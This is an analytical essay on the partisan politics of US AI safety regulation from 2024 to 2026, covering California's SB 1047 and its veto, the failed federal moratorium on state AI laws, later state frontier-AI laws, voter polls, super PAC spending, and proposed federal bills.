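The administration was much more willing to compel companies that refused to cooperate with the military. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A newsletter post written during the dispute, *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, described the Pentagon as close to using one of "two extreme options" that would harm national security. One was to declare Anthropic a military supply-chain risk, which would keep defense contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. The other was to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Some Republicans had objected when Biden used that law merely to collect information. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic sued.

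The dispute only partly fits the argument over safety rules, because a company was trying to restrict how the government used AI, rather than the other way round. But it does show that the administration's hands-off approach had limits. In June, senior officials had also discussed having the government acquire stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A party that opposes government control of business on principle would normally oppose such a plan.

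The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also changed direction. The 2025 Action Plan had called for a review of the FTC's Biden-era investigations in case they overly burdened AI innovation. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC was using its long-standing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it could investigate safety without the new AI regulation that Republicans opposed.

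Trump's comments were more hostile to safety. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails, Trump called worries about AI safety a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a president with a "high IQ", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). His remarks were hard to reconcile with his government's actions, since his June order had treated some of the dangers as real.

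### Trump on superintelligence

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order to replace the old term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as the start of an era. By October he was calling anyone who said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, though the order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*).

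On November 6, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted more of it (Previty 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but given his new vocabulary, Trump was probably endorsing AI in general and not the creation of machines beyond human control.

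Two weeks later he sounded more cautious. He met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Shenzhen. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But on November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI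 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It is unclear how much this will change. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found few concrete results from the trip. Still, Biden could have said much the same about guardrails and human control.

### Whether party positions follow the president

The events of 2026 did not reverse the partisan sorting that had begun with the 2024 platforms. Trump did not change his position on whether the government should impose new binding rules on AI developers, the question that had divided the parties most clearly. Republicans in Congress mostly agreed with him. Shortly after the June order, Representative Vince Fong of California told NOTUS that more regulation now would "stifle innovation". Loyalty to Trump can't fully explain the Republican position, because Republican officials were already wary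 of formal regulation in surveys from before ChatGPT, when there was no presidential position to follow.

Party positions on other questions seem to depend on who is president. The best evidence is the Defense Production Act. Some Republicans considered its use under Biden an abuse of power, and a Republican administration then threatened to use it far more aggressively. Republicans had also promised to repeal the order that contained government testing of frontier models, and Trump later offered his own version of that testing. Fong called Trump "the strongest voice" on why America must lead in AI, and said his leadership was critical. If many Republican members think that way, a president who moved toward stricter oversight might bring a good part of his party with him.

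A simpler explanation for the June order is that the technology had changed. Biden's order dealt largely with abilities that models might develop. By 2026, models were good enough at finding software vulnerabilities that Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. A Democratic president might have responded the same way, perhaps with compulsory rules. Trump also changed his position within weeks, postponing the May order and then signing the June one, while neither party's position on regulation changed. This suggests that some of his statements were reactions to whoever had spoken to him last, and that other Republicans may not treat every statement as a cue.

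## California's SB 1047: a dispute inside the Democratic Party

In the summer of 2024, while the national parties were taking opposite sides on Biden's executive order, California Democrats split over a much stricter measure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Both chambers of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

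### What the bill required

The final text, California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, but only if that computing cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained a covered model became responsible for the result if it spent more than $10 million on at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Most businesses that build products on other companies' models spend far less than that.

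The bill was about "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

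The third item is close to what researchers mean by losing control of AI. Harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026 and had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

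The bill would have let each developer judge whether its model was safe enough to release, whereas the Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for a license. But releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been illegal, and the attorney general could have sued. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

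Legislators amended the bill ten times. The early version would have asked developers for a "positive safety determination", which Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The final text required only reasonable care, and let courts consider how a developer's precautions compared with its competitors'. In August, Wiener also dropped the penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to Bustamante. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained, mainly to approve rules such as updates to the computing threshold.

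Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with some of the changes to the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (quoted in techyes, *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*). Most of the bill's other industry critics did not change their minds.

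### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, and Encode Justice was a youth group. Economic Security California Action wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for what its director called their "unchecked power". According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office, all three of his coauthors were Democrats. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill.

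Wiener called the bill a "light touch" that wrote into law commitments the largest companies had already made. That is partly true, but nobody could sue the companies for breaking their voluntary commitments of 2023. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* contrasts the industry's warnings and pledges of 2023 with its response to a bill that would have enforced some of those pledges.

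Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, said the decision was "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill. According to KQED, he said he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. Leicht warned that opponents could easily dismiss such allies as just wanting to slow AI down to protect their own interests.

The best-known Democratic opponent was Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker from San Francisco, who called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Politico reported speculation that she opposed it because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other California Democrats in the House also asked Newsom to veto the bill. They thought it focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the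 expense of harms AI was already causing, and that it would hurt open-source development.

Open-source developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can copy and change them. The bill worried them because it extended a developer's duty of care to some copies that other people had altered, so a developer had to consider what strangers might do with its model. It did not require anyone to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that the duty of care would discourage companies from releasing models that startups depended on.

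OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Axios' *California AI bill heads to governors desk* (2024) reports that technology groups were pushing for federal legislation instead, while supporters thought the bill would be useful "while Congress drags its feet". Congress passed no safety rules for frontier developers that year, so waiting for federal legislation meant having no binding rules, at least for a while.

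### The votes

Republicans mostly did not vote on SB 1047 in its early committees. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that on May 16, five Democrats on a Senate committee voted for the bill and the two Republicans did not vote. In June, an Assembly committee approved it 8–0, and its three Republicans did not vote, according to Open States. Passing a bill in California takes a majority of all members, so not voting has much the same effect as voting no but keeps a legislator's opposition off the record.

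By August, those three Republicans had all decided to vote no. The roll call in California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) gives names but not parties. Sorted by party, the 48–16 vote of August 28 looks like this:

| Assembly members | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32–1, with seven members not voting (LegiScan's *Votes*). Opposition had grown by August 29, when the Senate approved an amended, weaker version by 30–9 (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Republicans held nine of the 40 seats by then, so the August totals are consistent with a nearly party-line vote, although Senator Scott Wiener's office called it bipartisan.

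### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he thought California had a role in managing risks to national security. He also thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. A smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". The bill also took no account of whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

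Newsom's point about small models is good. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but it had no power to remove the $100 million minimum, so a model that cost less would have stayed exempt however dangerous it was. But this is a reason for a broader law, which Newsom did not propose. His point about basic tasks is weaker. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon still has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails.

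Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber welcomed the veto and warned that the bill would have endangered the state's position as a global hub for AI. It is hard to know how much this concern mattered to Newsom. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) describes him as siding with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

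### Polls on the bill

Supporters said the public backed the bill. After the Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the "vast majority of Californians support this bill". After the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) accused Newsom of disregarding public opinion. AIPI, the think tank that had commissioned polls on AI since 2023, found clear majorities of Californians in favor, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more voters against the bill than for it.

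AIPI had told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The Chamber had told them that it would create a new regulatory agency and might cost small startups billions in fines. The Chamber's description was more misleading. The bill did not cover a startup unless it had spent many millions of dollars on computing, and a first fine could reach $1 billion only for a model that had cost $10 billion to train. AIPI's description was closer to the text but left out every argument against the bill.

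These overall percentages don't show whether Republicans and Democrats disagreed, but the wording probably affected the two parties differently. In the 2023 Vanderbilt poll, Republican support was much lower when the question included a complaint about big government, while Democratic support hardly changed. The Chamber's mention of a new agency likely put off more Republicans than Democrats for the same reason. AIPI's wording gave Republicans less reason to see the bill as an expansion of government, so it may have made the parties look closer than they would have been after a real campaign.

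### Party or ties to the industry

One interpretation of SB 1047 is that the first serious fight over catastrophic AI risk divided people by their ties to the technology industry, not by party. Outside the legislature, a good deal of evidence suggests that party didn't matter much. Wiener and Pelosi, Democrats from the same city, disagreed on the bill. Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz all endorsed Trump in July 2024, but a few weeks later they took opposite sides on the bill, with Musk on the same side as a Hollywood union.

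In the Assembly, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans who voted supported the bill. That 69-point gap is about twice the widest party gap in any of the 2023 polls on regulating AI. Most people remember the fight as one among Democrats because Democrats held such large majorities that only they could pass or stop the bill. In a closely divided legislature, the same votes would have looked much more like an ordinary party dispute.

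Representing a district near the industry does not explain the Democratic votes very well either. Of the seven Democrats who voted no, only Evan Low represented part of Silicon Valley. Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Google's headquarters in Mountain View, voted yes, as did both Assembly members from San Francisco. Jacqui Irwin, who represented suburbs northwest of Los Angeles, voted for the bill in committee and against it on the floor. Campaign donations or personal contacts might explain more than geography, but the roll call cannot show that.

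"Ties to the industry" is also too broad, because the industry was divided. Anthropic cautiously favored the final bill, while OpenAI, which built similar models and would have had the same duties, opposed it. Investors and open-source developers mainly worried about losing access to models that other companies had paid to train. The losses people expected from the bill seem to be a better guide to their position than whether they worked in technology.

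### What became of the opposition

Leicht argued in December 2024 that the bill's failure had left a "galvanized opposition". The bill's critics had kept campaigning despite large concessions, and he expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and which arguments to use. Others go further and argue that SB 1047 created an organized opposition to AI safety laws, which then allied with Republicans.

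Some of what happened in 2025 fits this account. In March OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for federal preemption. House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. Technology companies and investors began funding campaign groups that opposed candidates who favored strict AI rules. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had said they preferred a federal law to a state one, but a year later some of them were willing to accept a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them.

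But the alliance with Republicans began before the fight over SB 1047 ended. Seven weeks before the Assembly voted, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. When Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, they also objected to Democratic policies on cryptocurrency and taxes, so they would probably have supported him without SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce had been lobbying against regulation for generations. The bill gave such groups a reason to work together on AI, and perhaps some practice, but most of them already existed and had political allies.

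SB 1047's opponents did not move to the Republican side as a group either. Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna voted against the budget bill that contained the ban on state AI laws, though they had many other reasons to do so. The Senate then removed the ban 99–1 after a handful of Republicans objected, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Musk, the most famous supporter of SB 1047, went to work for Trump in January 2025, so a person's position on SB 1047 did not reliably predict which party they would help.

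The bill's supporters stayed organized too. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised more work on AI safety legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom set up a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the group's report in support of his next bill, SB 53, which concentrated on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

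## The attempt to block state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

While Congress passed no binding rules for frontier AI, state legislators kept writing their own. By May 2025, states and localities had enacted or were considering about 1,000 bills to regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Large technology companies and most Republican leaders in Congress wanted the federal government to preempt these laws. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to two major bills in 2025 and failed both times, partly because other Republicans objected.

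### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the first version of the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last category includes fairly simple programs that score job applicants or people seeking government benefits, so the ban would have covered far more than frontier AI.

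Before the House voted, Republicans there limited the moratorium to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reports. The interstate commerce limit made little difference, because nearly all commercial AI crosses state lines. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee stopped her. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

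At a hearing the day before the vote, Jay Obernolte, who had led the House task force for the Republicans, argued that a moratorium would help small companies and make a federal law easier to pass. He said state legislators had resisted a federal privacy law because they felt "a creative ownership" of their own privacy laws, and that they would do the same with AI. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that people expected Congress to rein in technology companies, "not to give them blanket immunity". Obernolte and Trahan wrote a preemption bill together a year later.

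### Broadband money

Republicans had to change the moratorium to comply with the Senate's rules. Most bills need 60 votes to advance there, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority if its provisions directly affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws alone wouldn't qualify, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, applied it only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. To get the money, they would have to stop regulating AI for ten years, as The Texas Tribune (2025) explains. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

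A state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money, but the parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said a loophole endangered all $42 billion of an existing broadband program, more than 80 times the size of the new fund. Critics feared that a state could lose its earlier broadband grants too if it accepted some of the new money and then enforced an AI law.

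### Opposition on the right

Republican senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed the moratorium early, The Texas Tribune reports. Opponents also included 40 state attorneys general, as well as state legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy.

Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Senate and House leaders on June 27. They praised the rest of the bill and supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI as examples of sensible state laws. They complained that Congress was burying the moratorium in a huge bill "without a thoughtful public debate".

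Religious conservatives had their own reasons. The National Association of Evangelicals wrote that people, unlike machines, are made in the image of God, and that technology must not harm their dignity. Child-safety groups worried about chatbots that form sexual or harmful relationships with children. Encode, which had helped sponsor SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, helped lead a coalition that included the NAACP, teachers and conservative family groups.

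Catastrophic risk played a small part in this campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based nonprofit, planned ads on Newsmax and Fox News streaming to remind viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had warned about superhuman AI "going rogue". But most Republican opponents talked about children, artists and states' rights, and none of these concerns requires believing that AI might kill millions of people.

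Supporters of the moratorium warned that companies would struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules and that China would benefit. Google and OpenAI also wanted Congress to take over AI regulation from the states (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The failed compromise and the vote

On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium. Axios (2025) reports that the moratorium exempted state laws that protect children online and those that protect people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn cared about the second exemption because Tennessee, home to much of the country music industry, had passed the ELVIS Act to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices.

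The exemptions were weaker than they looked because they covered only laws that did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have challenged almost any state AI law in court by arguing that its burden was too great. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI regulation, warned that even the ELVIS Act might fail the test. The Senate Commerce Committee included ARI's objection in a collection of criticism, *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

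Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She listed bills on privacy and AI that Congress had failed to pass and added, "you know who has passed it? It is our states" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1, during 27 hours of votes on the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

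### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the 99-1 vote showed how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators of both parties (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). She may be right about voters, since 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation in a poll that April (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). But the vote is a misleading measure of what senators wanted.

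If all 47 Democrats supported the amendment, the four Republicans who had opposed the moratorium early on gave it enough votes to pass. The other Republicans could not save the moratorium, and voting to keep it would only have given their opponents material for campaign ads. Cruz, who had spent weeks promoting the provision, voted to remove it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports his admission that many other senators did not want to have to take a position on it. He still thought the moratorium was a good idea. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed its defeat on China, Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

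The senators who opposed the moratorium did so for different reasons. Blackburn, who had been ready to accept a five-year version two days earlier, objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed a national law to replace them. Paul was generally suspicious of federal power. John Cornyn of Texas worried about his state's new AI law but was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI at all. Many Democrats wanted to keep state laws whatever Congress did.

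The House vote is no better as a measure of opinion, because members were voting on taxes, health care and immigration at the same time. Members of neither chamber had to choose between state and federal regulation of AI while the outcome was in doubt. The episode does show that Republican leaders could not rely on their own senators to block state laws without replacing them.

### The defense bill and the December order

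Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for AI, promised after the vote to keep working on preemption. In November 2025, Republican leaders looked for a way to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so congressional leaders often add measures to it that might fail alone. Trump supported the attempt, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI.

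Hawley, Greene and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against it, according to a news story reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Sanders had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, and Greene had been one of his most loyal supporters in Congress until their split that fall. Forty-three faith leaders also wrote to Congress, MacKenzie reports in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. In early December, Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in".

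On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, a version of Cruz's threat that didn't require a vote in Congress. Trump also told his advisers to recommend a "minimally burdensome" federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The proposal was to exempt child-safety laws, which answered one of Blackburn's objections.

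An executive order can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the administration would need Congress to pass a law preempting it or a court to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Since the order, the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption on roughly these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

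### The state laws at stake

Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the threat. Three states with Democratic governors and legislatures passed laws specifically about frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

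| Law | Signed | Main duties for large developers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

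These laws are milder than SB 1047, since they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks. None requires a license. New York's law has a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is very little for the companies it covers.

New York's bill won support from both parties. The state Senate passed it 58–1 in June 2025, when Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. The Assembly passed it 119–22, with at least 16 Republican votes. By contrast, only two Republicans in the California Assembly had voted for SB 1047. New York's bill dealt with the same kind of danger but was less strict, and it reached a vote before Trump had told Republicans that he wanted to stop state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after his December order, once legislators had agreed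 to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

### What Trump voters thought

The best-known surveys of Trump voters on preemption come from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank focused on marriage and children. The institute had itself publicly warned against preemption several times and joined the coalition of child-safety groups against the 2025 moratorium.

In its first poll, Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 percentage points, according to Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. A larger survey followed in January 2026, with almost 6,200 respondents, many of them in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). About 80% of voters nationwide wanted Congress to make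 AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. Sixty-nine percent supported major fines for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each person about a candidate for Congress, randomly choosing the candidate's party and one position on AI. They then asked whether the position made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Random assignment separates the effect of the position from the effect of the party label.

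Supporting liability for companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationwide were roughly neutral about candidates who supported preemption. In the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, these voters turned against Republican candidates who supported it, but in the most Democratic states they favored such candidates. Toscano and Stone suggest that local politics explains the difference. Voters in a conservative state may trust their own legislature to write AI laws, while Republicans in California may not trust theirs.

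This finding is bad news for preemption where Republican members of Congress most fear primary challenges. But it doesn't support Toscano and Stone's claim, at the end of their section on candidates, that no position favorable to the AI industry can win votes. They found some Republicans who liked preemption, and more people agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%) with a statement by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, about cutting red tape so that American companies can win. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people in surveys often say an issue would change their vote when it would not.

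The institute defends its questions by pointing out that some respondents accused it of pro-AI bias. That is weak evidence, because people with strong opinions often think a neutral question favors the other side. Still, the liability results are so lopsided that wording is unlikely to explain them.

In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Hawley makes a similar argument, urging fellow Republicans to see the political advantage in being more skeptical of AI. He talks about data centers raising electricity bills, and about chatbots harming children and challenging people's religious beliefs. These worries are closer to voters' daily lives than the loss of human control.

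### Campaign money

Both sides also prepared to spend heavily on elections. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Forbes described a $150 million lobbying war over state AI laws in November 2025. ARI was a leading group on the states' side. Some of its money came from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk.

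The largest group on the industry's side was Leading the Future, a type of political group called a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wanted a single national framework for AI instead of strict state laws. Meta funded separate groups to influence state elections.

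Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were thus funding opposing networks, and the two companies had also taken opposite sides on SB 1047.

Neither network belonged to a party. Each had one affiliate for Republican candidates and another for Democrats:

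- Leading the Future backed Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, and Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running in Illinois. It opposed Alex Bores, the Democratic sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a primary for a House seat in Manhattan.
- Public First's affiliates backed Bores. They also ran ads for two Republicans, Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

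This is a sensible strategy for groups that expect to need votes from both parties, whichever one controls Congress. It also gives politicians in each party a reason to disagree with their own leaders on AI. In Karol's account of how parties change, organized groups make an issue partisan by allying with one party. The main AI groups had so far avoided that, at least with their campaign money.

### The bills of 2026

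After two failures, supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for it. Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium but had never opposed preemption in principle, proposed a broad AI bill. Its title forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI and includes a pledge to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading AI developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Large developers would also have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted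 in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which had covered almost every use of AI. But it still covered laws about developing models, which California, New York and Illinois had passed to deal with catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators had approved their bill only weeks earlier. Critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that Congress would set a ceiling on safety rules. A federal floor would still let states demand more.

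House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan, a fellow Democrat, supported it. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. One AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

She and Obernolte then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would require developers of frontier AI to manage their risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with stricter duties for larger companies. It would override state rules on transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft. In a statement published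 by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", partly because its preemption was narrower. Obernolte had defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, with no federal rules to replace them. He said the new bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

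By September, Senate negotiators were considering stricter rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Trump's June order had specifically avoided creating any power to block models.

| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal rules offered in return |
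|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, for states that took the new money | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exceptions | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits and disclosure of catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk | Risk management, audits and incident reports |
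| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

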